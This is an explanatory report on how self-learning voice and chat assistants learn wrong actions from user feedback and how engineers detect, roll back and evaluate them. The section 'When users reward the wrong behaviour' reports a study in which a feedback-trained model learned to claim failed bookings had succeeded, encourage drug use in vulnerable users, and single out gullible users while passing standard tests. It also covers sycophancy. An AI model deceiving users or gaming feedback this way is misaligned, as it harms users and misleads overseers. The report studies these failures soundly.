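# Correcting Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Assistants: Detection, Rollback and Safe Retraining

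## How a self-learning assistant works and what counts as a defective action

A self-learning conversational assistant answers spoken or typed requests and changes its own behaviour based on records of how people reacted to its earlier answers. By 2020, one such system had been running behind Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for more than nine months. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, who built it, believed it was the first in production at that scale (*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, 2020). Such an assistant can learn to handle new requests without anyone writing a rule or labelling an example for each one, but it also learns things nobody intended, and some of them are wrong. Correcting defective actions means detecting these mistakes, stopping them and undoing them without breaking something that worked.

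### From a spoken request to an action

Suppose someone tells a smart speaker to "play a song by Taylor Swift". *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps for handling such a request. First, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and scores its confidence in the transcription. Second, a language-understanding component produces several interpretations of the text and ranks them. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) breaks this same request into a domain (music), an intent (play a song) and a slot, which is a detail that fills in the intent (artist: Taylor Swift). Third, a routing component picks one interpretation and one skill, the application that will serve the request. Fourth, the skill acts and produces the reply.

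Commercial assistants route requests among thousands of skills, and many of these can serve the same intent. Some can do so only under certain conditions, such as when the device has a screen. *Neural Model Robustness for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) studies a system in which one module lists the candidate skills for each request, on average between five and eight, and a neural network ranks them.

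The list of candidate skills also changes after the network is trained, because developers add, extend or split skills. Li and colleagues tested their models on traffic that imitated such changes. Accuracy was 23 to 41 percentage points below the baseline score on ordinary test data, depending on the model's design. Adding random extra skills to the candidate lists during training removed the drop.

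Assistants built on large language models still have to choose among capabilities, but the model now makes the choice. Amazon rebuilt Alexa+ around such models in 2025 and gave it "experts", which it defines as groups of systems, capabilities, programming interfaces and instructions. Luu Tran, an Amazon engineer, said in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that the model picks an expert, then one of the expert's commands, then the values to put into the command. Tran thought picking the expert was probably the most important and most difficult step, since an error there is very hard to recover from. Coding agents make a similar choice; according to *The Router Within* (2026), Claude Code and Codex load the name and description of every installed skill (a written instruction in plain language), and the model decides which ones to read in full.

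### Why satisfaction does the teaching

A router can be trained on past requests that people have labeled with the right skill, but Park and colleagues argue that this is slow and expensive. Annotators have to judge whether the user had a bad experience, which component caused it and what the request meant, and their guidelines may be outdated or may not match what users expect. A deeper problem, according to Kachuee and Lee (2022) in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, is that more than one skill can often serve a request, so no label is clearly correct. If two music services both have a song, an annotator can't tell from the words alone which service the user would prefer.

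Other sources of labels are limited. A model that copies an older, rule-based router may not learn much beyond the rules. Park and colleagues take labels from users who rephrase a request after it fails. This works when users rephrase, but Kachuee and colleagues note that some give up instead.

Engineers use a *reward*, a number that represents how satisfied the user was with an action. Alexa's reward combines direct and indirect feedback with the output of predictive models. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft bot whose reward came mainly from the user's reply when the bot asked whether its solution had helped. Microsoft also recorded clicks and requests for a human agent.

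Computer scientists call this kind of learning problem a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines pulls one lever and sees what that machine pays, but not what the others would have paid. The problem is "contextual" because the gambler gets some information before each pull. For an assistant, the information is the request and its circumstances, and the levers are the candidate skills.

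The assistant chooses actions using a *policy*, Π(*a* | *x*), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in context *x*. For three candidate actions, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The assistant samples one action according to these probabilities and observes a reward *r*, and the episode ends. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

Unlike a label, which gives the right answer, a reward only scores the action the assistant took. If the assistant picks one music service and the user's reaction scores 0.7, the record doesn't show whether the other service would have scored 0.9. The policy therefore has to occasionally try actions other than the one it currently rates highest (exploration), and a few users get a worse action as a result. The missing scores for untried actions also make it hard to evaluate a new policy using an old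 policy's records, and the statistical corrections for this have their own errors.

The bandit model is also a simplification. In Microsoft's bot, a long conversation could take place between the policy's choice and the question about whether the problem was solved. Karampatziakis and colleagues ignored this delay and credited the whole reward to that one choice, because a policy for entire conversations would have needed far more data and engineering.

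### The loop of logging, retraining, testing and release

While a policy, called the *logging policy*, serves requests, the system stores the context, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward. Engineers train a replacement on recent records, and a program uses the logs to estimate how the replacement would behave and compares the estimates with limits that experts have set. In Kachuee and colleagues' design, a failed check stops the release and a person investigates. Otherwise, the new policy goes live automatically and starts producing the records for the next round. In their main experiment, they updated the policy once a week, usually training on two weeks of traffic. Karampatziakis and colleagues mention once a day as a typical schedule.

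At that pace, there is little time before each release for a long A/B test, which compares the two policies on separate groups of customers. Kachuee and colleagues designed their loop to work without one. A bad update therefore reaches every customer at once, and the researchers warn that it can spoil the experience for many of them until the next refresh.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent self-learning system, a customer-service agent for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan. An external language model continuously inspects the agent's conversations, and the failures it confirms become training material. Each new version must pass a simulated test and a comparison on live traffic before a person approves its release. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The agent learns from diagnosed failures and their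 repairs, which are more informative than a satisfaction score alone, but its training material still comes from its own behaviour.

### What makes an action defective

Park and colleagues count any turn that leaves the user dissatisfied as a defect. This definition includes a lot of noise, so they narrow it to defects that are likely to cause "repeated and systematic" dissatisfaction and that the component in question could learn to avoid. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) starts from incidents that users report. These usually involve a small but important part of traffic, where the reward is not very reliable.

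A *defective action* is one that the assistant has learned to take and that fails or harms the user in an identifiable kind of request.

Ponnusamy and colleagues describe a system that rewrites a request before the language-understanding step, so that "play maj and dragons" becomes "play imagine dragons". But it also learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". They explain that in such cases the records may cover a period when the original request usually failed and people settled for something similar. The system treated this second choice as a correction and could then give it to people who had asked for the original. In an experiment by Kachuee and colleagues, the self-learning policy sent "play announcement" to a skill for fetching messages, where the older policy had correctly chosen the announcement skill.

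A one-off error leaves nothing to unlearn, and the request will probably go right if the user repeats it. For example, a door slams and the recogniser transcribes "lamp" as "lamb", or the policy explores and draws a candidate that it rates at 2%. Such deliberate draws made up between 0.13% and 0.28% of choices in the four policies that Kachuee and colleagues evaluated, but across tens of millions of requests a week they still produce many odd answers. Engineers can't tell from a single complaint whether an error was one-off, so they have to replay the request or find others like it.

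A fault in a fixed rule is harder to distinguish from a learned fault, because both repeat consistently. Microsoft's bot had a hand-written rule that favoured step-by-step troubleshooting dialogues over support articles. The rule was reasonable in general but worked poorly for uncommon problems that had an article and no dialogue. Retraining can't change a rule that sits outside the policy, so somebody has to edit it. In the loop Jiang and colleagues describe, an attribution step before any training decides whether the failure came from the model or from a written skill, a tool or the surrounding software. If the model didn't cause the fault, the step sends it to whoever maintains the faulty part, because training on it would at best teach the model to work around it.

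### How a better average can break a lamp

The following example and its numbers are invented. An assistant handles a million requests a week and scores satisfaction from 0 to 1. People often say "turn off the jazz" or "turn off the radio" while a speaker is playing. The old policy tends to send these requests to the wrong one of two music services, so the music keeps playing. After retraining, the policy has learned to send any request that begins with "turn off" to the service that is playing, if there is one. This is right about 50 times out of 51. In the remaining case, the person said "turn off the lamp", and the assistant stops the music and leaves the lamp on.

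| Kind of request (invented) | Requests a week | Mean reward, old policy | Mean reward, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off" the music or radio | 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "Turn off the lamp" while music plays | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 949,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 0.885 | 0.899 |

The music requests gain 50,000 × 0.30 = 15,000 points of reward, and the lamp requests lose 1,000 × 0.90 = 900. Average reward clearly rises, so the update will pass a test that measures only the average.

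Splitting the test by domain can still miss the defect. Suppose home automation receives 200,000 of the million requests. The diverted lamp requests are 0.5% of those, so the new policy agrees with the old one on 99.5% of the domain's requests. Kachuee and Lee treat home automation as critical in their experiments and require at least 99% agreement there, so this update would pass if agreement were averaged over the domain.

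Kachuee and colleagues warn that a new model may get worse at routing rare kinds of request while its average improves. In *From Demo to Production*, Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026), who built video search for Alexa+, found that measures weighted by traffic can look good even when low-volume requests fail. They worry most about failures on requests that look trivial, such as asking for a show by name, because customers expect those to always work. They therefore over-represent such requests in their test set. On those requests, their full system scored 0.70 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.51 for a version built for speed.

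Tran compared the early work on Alexa+ to squeezing a balloon. Telling the language model which lights were in a household improved how it handled "turn on the lights" but made it worse at playing music. The parallel with learning is loose, because people made those changes to the model's instructions by hand. The parallel is even looser for a complaint in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, a German reviewer's account of a week with Alexa+. The reviewer named a lamp and a brightness, and the assistant tried to turn up the heating. Nothing shows that it had learned to do this, and several readers replied that theirs worked well.

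### Where the learned behaviour sits, and what undoing it means

How hard it is to take back a defective action depends on where the assistant keeps what it has learned.

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The routing model of Ahuja and colleagues has about 12 million of them. Training changes many weights slightly, and no single weight records that lamps go to the music service. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that once an experience is spread across weights, its scope is hard to locate, and deleting it or tracing its origin is much harder than in an external store. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) says that "parametric memory has no tombstone", the mark that some databases leave in place of a deleted record.

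That leaves two ways to undo the lamp error. Engineers can restore last week's weights, which fixes the lamp but loses the 15,000 points gained on music. Or they can train the network further until it handles the lamp correctly, then check what else changed. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, calls for tests of whether a change inside the model alters only the intended behaviour or spreads silently to unrelated contexts.

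A rewrite can be undone almost completely if it is stored in a lookup table. Ponnusamy and colleagues store each original request with its replacement in a fast database. Removing the Carter Five error means deleting one row, which leaves every other row unchanged. But a job mines the logs for new rewrites every day, and it may find the same misleading pattern and add the row again. To prevent this, the system compares how often people run into trouble with and without the rewrite, and a blocklist keeps the rewrite out of the table if it does significantly worse.

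Many language-model agents store what they learn as text, such as notes about a user, lessons from failed attempts and written skills for later runs. *MemSkill* (2026), a system for managing these memories, starts with four operations: insert, update, delete and skip. A person can read a bad entry and delete it, which isn't possible with a trained weight. But by then the entry may have affected other parts of the system, especially if the system keeps both text and trained weights. For these hybrid systems, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists as open questions which store has authority when two conflict, and where an erroneous update can be rolled back.

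Engineers have four responses to a defective action, such as stopping the music when asked to turn off the lamp. A *hot-fix* is a hand-written rule that overrides the policy on the affected requests, such as one that sends any request mentioning a lamp to home automation. A *rollback* restores an earlier version of the policy, or of the table or notes it acts on. *Remediation* changes what the assistant has learned so that it turns off the lamp without a hand-written rule; Ahuja and colleagues do this by mixing reported examples into the training data. A *guard-rail* is a test that an update must pass before release. For instance, engineers can replay "turn off the lamp" with music on and hold the update back if the music stops.

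## Studies of user behaviour: which signals reveal a wrong learned action

A wrong learned action can be corrected only after someone notices it. When a user wants the lamp off and the assistant stops the music instead, the user may repeat the request, say "stop", complain, or use the switch. Engineers see only what reaches the log, where a user who silently uses the switch looks much like a satisfied one.

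### What people do after a wrong action

When users show dissatisfaction, they mostly repeat or rephrase their request. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button.

A retry is useful because the second wording often shows what the person wanted the first time. But some repeats aren't complaints. Someone who says "volume up" three times probably wants it louder each time. In a text chat, it's even harder to tell a correction from a next step. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit criticism of the first plot. By that standard, more than half of users' later messages in their labelled conversations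 contained feedback, little of it positive. Presumably some of those messages came from users who liked the earlier response and wanted to add to it.

Interruption is a stronger sign of trouble. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who says "call chris", hears "Calling chris", says "stop" and then says "call christina". Without that last request, the "stop" would be hard to interpret, since people also say it to end a song. Text users can't talk over a reply, so Hong and colleagues looked for people who answered within 30 seconds and too fast to have read the reply, given its length. They found 756 cases.

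Abandonment is harder to interpret, because people also leave when they have what they came for, but knowing the task helps. Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, mention 30 seconds of playback as a common sign that a music request went well, and suggest that a ticket booking could count as a success if the user doesn't cancel within about five minutes. For social chatbots at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took it as a good sign if the user wrote again within ten minutes, whereas a user who speaks to a voice-controlled lamp again that soon may well be having trouble with it.

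Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. Park and colleagues had Alexa ask "Did I answer your question?" after 0.01% of requests of certain kinds. Trained annotators then judged 7,447 of these exchanges. About 35% of the replies were neither yes nor no. The most common of these was silence, which usually followed a good experience. When people did say yes or no, the annotators agreed with them 97.4% of the time. However, Alexa couldn't ask people who had interrupted it, so the survey left out the group most likely to be unhappy. Ratings have a similar gap because hardly anyone gives them. In one case, 40,000 conversations drew 65 dislikes, or 0.16%. A defect confined to a thousand requests a week would therefore draw very few.

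Microsoft's support bot also recorded when customers asked for a human agent. Such a request is a fairly clear sign of failure unless the customer wanted a person from the start, but the signal is available only where the service has human agents. Direct complaints are the most informative signal because they can name both the request and the action the user expected. They are also rare, and the operator may get only one chance to respond. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to resolve the problem.

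Operators can combine these signals. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector for language-model agents that gives explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down or a failed tool call, a weight of 1.0, and implicit ones 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, takes the highest result, and sends the conversation for diagnosis if that result reaches 0.7 or if there is any explicit signal. Because it doesn't add scores, 0.5 signals alone can't reach the threshold, however many a conversation contains. The scheme also counts an abrupt exit as explicit, which seems to give it too much weight, since many satisfied users leave abruptly.

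### How well models predict dissatisfaction

Most users do not rate the assistant's responses, so operators train models to predict whether users were satisfied. Park and colleagues built a cascade for Alexa that used the user's survey answer if there was one. Otherwise, it used the prediction of a model trained on 1.3 million survey responses or, if that model was not confident, the prediction of a model trained on annotators' labels. When the annotator-trained model was used alone, 77% of the turns it flagged were dissatisfying (precision), and it caught 47% of all dissatisfying turns (recall). The full cascade had a precision of 81% and a recall of 60%.

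Kachuee and colleagues had about 891,000 labelled Alexa conversations, but few labels where they would help most. Satisfied turns outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than 20 to 1, and many outside developers' skills had fewer than ten examples. The team therefore started with unlabelled conversations, shuffling requests or replies between them and training a network to tell the real conversations from the shuffled ones. They then trained it further on the labels. The network needed far fewer labels than one trained on labels alone. On skills missing from the training data, it did better even when both networks had every available label. However, the team defined satisfaction leniently, counting replies that annotators rated merely "okay" as satisfying.

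Studies of text chatbots have found the task no easier. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on 824 messages from people who had marked which of ChatGPT's replies dissatisfied them. On a measure combining precision and recall, the best method scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. One method that looked for unusual messages rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could compare each message with the user's previous one. This helped with messages like "SHORTER", which are hard to interpret alone. But in another test, models classified a sudden change of topic as dissatisfaction when a satisfied programmer had simply pasted in the next piece of code. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts, has a "cannot judge" label for cases such as a new error message pasted in without comment.

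Stronger models do better but overestimate user satisfaction. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to replies, using equal numbers of each. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 models were better at recognising good replies than bad ones. A model the team trained on user feedback recognised 72.4% of the bad replies. Live traffic is much less balanced than this test. With 20 satisfied turns for each dissatisfied one, Claude's error rates would produce between three and four false alarms for every bad turn it caught.

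These figures somewhat understate the chance of finding a learned defect, because the defect repeats. If the same request fails a thousand times a week, a detector that misses 40% of bad turns at random will still flag about 600 of them. Systematic misses are more dangerous, because more traffic won't expose the defect if nearly everyone with a lamp problem uses the switch and says nothing.

### How Alexa learned to rewrite requests

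The rewriting system that Ponnusamy and colleagues built for Alexa uses customers' retries to repair requests. It processes three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and groups requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. It converts each request into an interpretation, so that "play despicable me" becomes a music request for an album of that name, and treats different wordings with the same interpretation as equivalent.

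The system counts how often each interpretation follows each of the others, and adds an ending to every session. The ending is "failure" if the person finished with something like "stop" or left after Alexa couldn't handle the request, and "success" otherwise. This model is an *absorbing Markov chain*. It is a Markov chain because the probability of the next step depends only on the current state, and the two endings are absorbing because nothing leads out of them.

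For a request *s*, the system scores each possible replacement *t*:

score(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × Σₙ Pₙ(*t* | *s*)

P(success | *t*) is the probability that a session ends in success right after *t*, and Pₙ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that someone who starts with *s* is at *t* after *n* steps. The system picks the replacement with the highest score and uses it if that score exceeds P(success | *s*), the chance that the original request succeeds immediately.

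Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people say "play maj and dragons", which always fails. Forty of them then say "play imagine dragons", 20 say "play magic dragons", 20 settle for "play pop music" and 20 give up. Three quarters of those who say "play magic dragons" go on to say "play imagine dragons". If "play imagine dragons" succeeds 90% of the time, its score is (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.75) × 0.90, or about 0.50. If "play pop music" succeeds 80% of the time, it scores 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so "play imagine dragons" wins. But if the band's songs had been missing from the catalogue during those three months, "play imagine dragons" would have scored zero, and the system would have learned to play pop music instead.

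Adding up paths of every possible length requires computing (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, where *Q* holds the probabilities of moving from one interpretation to another. This was impractical with about a million interpretations. Since about 97% of starting points reached an ending within a few steps, the team followed paths for only five steps and inverted a small matrix for each starting point.

The results go into the lookup table, a key-value store that maps each original request to its rewrite. The daily mining job also removes stale rewrites and, where two conflict, keeps the more recent one. In an A/B test of more than two weeks, the rewrites cut the defect rate by more than 30% compared with leaving the same kinds of request unchanged. Three months after release, the team compared individual rewrites with no rewrite. Among those that made a statistically significant difference, 11.8 made things better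 for every one that made them worse. Annotators had estimated a ratio of 12.0 before the launch.

That is a good record, but about one in 13 of the rewrites with a clear effect was harmful. The count may also have missed some harm. In the mining data, a session counts as successful if no failure was recorded, so if Alexa wrongly stops the music and the user walks over to the lamp without saying anything, the session is a success.

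### How a fix spoils the evidence about itself

A live rewrite changes the records used in the next round of mining. Suppose Alexa keeps transcribing requests for the song "Team" as "play theme". Users rephrase, and the system learns to rewrite "play theme" as "play team by lorde". The rewrite works, so users stop rephrasing. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, noticed that a model that ignores its own rewrites will then treat "play theme" as a successful request that needs no rewrite. It drops the rewrite, users start rephrasing again, the model relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

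Recording each rewrite as if the user had said it, the obvious remedy, causes the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works well until a faulty rewrite turns it into "play lady". Users then have to retry with "play la da dee by cody simpson". The records contain a path from the original request through "play lady" to the retry, so the original request looks defective even though the rewrite was at fault. The model may recover slowly or not at all.

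The 2022 team's correction keeps both versions of events and weights them by how well the rewrite has performed. Each time a rewrite comes between a request and the user's next one, the model stores three links:

- The link from the original request to the rewrite has weight α, the probability that people do better with the rewrite than without it.
- The link from the rewrite to the user's next request has weight β = α^ρ. The exponent ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two are in spelling and sound. A similar follow-up suggests that the user was still trying to get the same thing, so it lowers β.
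- The direct link from the original request to the next one, which leaves out the rewrite, has weight γ = 1 − αβ.

If α is 0.9 and ρ is 1, then β is 0.9 and γ is 0.19, so the model mostly treats the rewrite as a real step. If α falls to 0.2, γ rises to 0.96, so the model mostly ignores the rewrite and links what the user said first to what they said next.

To estimate α, the team compares requests that Alexa rewrote with the same requests when it did not rewrite them. A separate model rates how each interaction went. The resulting counts give a probability distribution for each group's success rate, and α is the probability that the rewritten group has the higher rate. The estimate uses the customer's own history if it is long enough, and all customers' histories otherwise.

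In offline tests, the corrected model scored 27.45% higher than the older model on the combined precision and recall of its rewrites. As both models retrained on new feedback, the corrected one improved while the older one got worse. A later A/B test ran for nearly six weeks in six languages, with daily updates. Defects fell by between 22.73% (German) and 31.22% (French) compared with the older rewriting system. For "play tokyo take out", the old system had substituted "tokyo takedown", while the new one found the right track.

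This correction still depends on the model that judges interactions and on having enough interactions. The team warns that if a popular rewrite suddenly turns bad, it could take about as much negative feedback to outweigh its good record. To use invented numbers again, suppose a rewrite has succeeded 95,000 times out of 100,000, the original request works 60% of the time, and every use of the rewrite now fails. The rewrite's average would fall below 60% only after more than 58,000 further failures. The team suggests giving recent records more weight and, in the meantime, relies on separate checks that refresh more often than the model does.

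Users also adapt to the assistant, and weighting rewrites differently cannot correct for that. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows how a model's scores can rise without the model improving on any single prompt, because users learn to send prompts it handles well. If people discover that the lamp command stops the music, they may use the switch instead, and the failing request will stop appearing in the logs.

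### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In the cases so far, the user knew that something had gone wrong, but users are sometimes pleased with a wrong response. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused, so the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

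In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, to play down the risks of things like smoking, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

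The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The assistant learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Two attempts at prevention had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on those standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

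The experiments used simulated users, which the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. They show that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common such users are. Later studies with real people suggest that they are common enough to matter, at least for flattery. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, although those replies could harm their judgment. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. OpenAI withdrew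 an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations that could have left the user with false beliefs, or in which the assistant made moral judgments or personal decisions on the user's behalf, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had already acted on the assistant's advice or judgment, often with signs of regret. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a better reply, and people who leave ratings aren't typical users. Still, the pattern is consistent with people marking an answer down only once they know how it has harmed them.

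Models that predict user approval can be wrong even when users' own feedback is sound. Nie and colleagues trained their social chatbots using a model that predicted which replies people would prefer. For one version, the preference model trained on user traffic favoured the new replies 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while a second model trained on internal conversations favoured them only 43.7% of the time. When real users got this version, a measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two models, as a warning.

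Some of these failures leave evidence that doesn't depend on what the user thinks. The failed booking, for example, leaves a tool error in the log however happy the customer was, and the detector in *TRACE* would flag that error. A flattering answer leaves no error message, so someone has to decide in advance what a good answer would be and test for it.

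## Theory: what logged data can prove about an updated policy

Before a new policy goes live, engineers want to know how satisfied users would be with it, but the log holds no rewards for actions that the logging policy didn't take. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's value (its average reward over all requests) from records made under a different policy. This estimate can be reliable under assumptions that a live assistant only partly meets, but the method is much less informative about rare requests.

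### Reweighting the records

Call the logging policy Π₀ and the new policy Π. The *inverse propensity* estimator gives each record a weight, which is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability (the propensity):

*w* = Π(*a* | *x*) / Π₀(*a* | *x*)

It then averages the weighted rewards over all *n* records:

V̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w* × *r*

To see why this works, take a single request *x*. The logging policy takes action *a* with probability Π₀(*a* | *x*), so the average contribution of a record of that request is

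Σₐ Π₀(*a* | *x*) × [Π(*a* | *x*) / Π₀(*a* | *x*)] × *r*(*x*, *a*) = Σₐ Π(*a* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *a*)

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the average reward that the new policy would earn on that request.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the conditions under which the estimate is *unbiased*, or right on average over repeated samples. The logging policy must give some probability to every action the new policy might take, and engineers must know those probabilities. The requests must be independent draws from the same mix that the new policy will face, and the reward for a given action on a given request must not change over time.

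Live assistants sometimes break each of these conditions. If the logging policy never tries an action, the estimator in effect scores that action zero. In Microsoft's support bot, hand-written rules could override the policy's choice, and Karampatziakis and colleagues found it hard to work out the correct probability of the resulting action. The bot also seeded its random choices with the user's ID and query, so that a repeated question would get the same answer. At one point the ID went blank for a large share of the traffic, which distorted the offline results. A music catalogue and the requests people make also change from week to week. As a simple check, Kachuee and colleagues look at whether the weights average about 1 before each release.

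Here are five logged requests, with invented numbers. As in the earlier example, the new policy tends to send any request beginning with "turn off" to the music service that is playing.

| Request | Skill that served it | Π₀ | Π | *w* | *r* | *w* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the jazz" | Other music service | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Turn off the radio" | Service that is playing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
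| "Turn off the lamp" | Home automation | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| "What's the weather?" | Weather | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Play some blues" | Music service | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 5.60, so the estimate is 5.60 / 5 = 1.12. That is impossible, because reward can't exceed 1.

### Variance, clipping and the doubly robust estimator

The radio request causes the problem because its record counts four times. The logging policy had only a 20% chance of picking the service that was playing, but picked it anyway. Suppose that on the first two requests, the playing service always earns 0.90 and the other service always earns 0.40. With the other three rows unchanged, the estimate is 0.42 if the logging policy picks the other service both times (a 64% chance), 1.12 if it picks each service once (32%), and 1.82 if it picks the playing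 service both times (4%).

These outcomes average 0.70, which is also the new policy's true value on the five requests if a lamp request earns nothing when it goes to a music service. The estimator is therefore correct on average, but each individual estimate is far off. The old policy's true value is 0.72, so the update is slightly harmful here, which nobody could tell from an estimate of 1.12. With millions of records these errors average out, but slowly if some of the weights are very large.

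The usual quick fix is to *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 2, the three possible estimates become 0.42, 0.76 and 1.10. They vary less, but they average 0.56, well below the true 0.70. When rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate. It also gives too little weight to the actions that the new policy would take much more often than the old one, which are the changes engineers most want to judge.

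Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their estimates for Alexa. The estimates' absolute values differed from the rewards they later measured in A/B tests, but the two had a correlation of 0.89. That makes the estimates more useful for ranking policies than for predicting the reward of any one policy.

Another option, the *direct method*, is to train a model r̂(*x*, *a*) that predicts the reward for any action on any request, and average its predictions over the new policy's choices. This avoids large weights, but the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. Because the model is trained on the old policy's actions, it may be accurate on actions that the new policy rarely takes and poor on those it takes often.

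Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches for contextual bandits, using a technique that statisticians already knew. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

V̂ = (1/*n*) Σ [ r̂(*x*, Π) + *w* × (*r* − r̂(*x*, *a*)) ]

Here r̂(*x*, Π) is the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's choices. The estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the recorded probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model predicts 0.80 for the playing service and 0.50 for the other one, both wrong by 0.10, and is right about everything else. The three possible estimates are 0.66, 0.75 and 0.83. Their expected value is still 0.70, but the spread is far smaller because the large weight now multiplies an error of 0.10 instead of a reward of 0.90.

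Suppose the model has seen hardly any lamp requests go to a music service and wrongly predicts a reward of 0.90 for them. The estimate for the five requests then rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Only a record of a lamp request that did go to a music service would reveal the error, and the table has none. In this example the logging policy sends a lamp request to a music service one time in ten, but a well-tuned policy would do so far less often.

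### How many records really count

The *effective sample size* measures how much the weights have thinned out the data:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

If all the weights are equal, *n*ₑ equals the number of records, and if one weight is much larger than the rest combined, it is close to 1. For the five requests in the table, it is 6.45² / 18.10, or about 2.3.

Karampatziakis and colleagues give a more sobering case. A logging policy has 20 possible actions and explores 10% of the time by drawing one of the 20 at random. Its favourite action therefore has a probability of 0.905 and each of the others 0.005. The new policy agrees with the favourite on half of all requests and picks some other action on the rest. With a million records, the sum works out as follows:

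- On the 500,000 requests where the policies agree, the log contains the favourite action about 452,500 times, with a weight of 1/0.905, or about 1.1.
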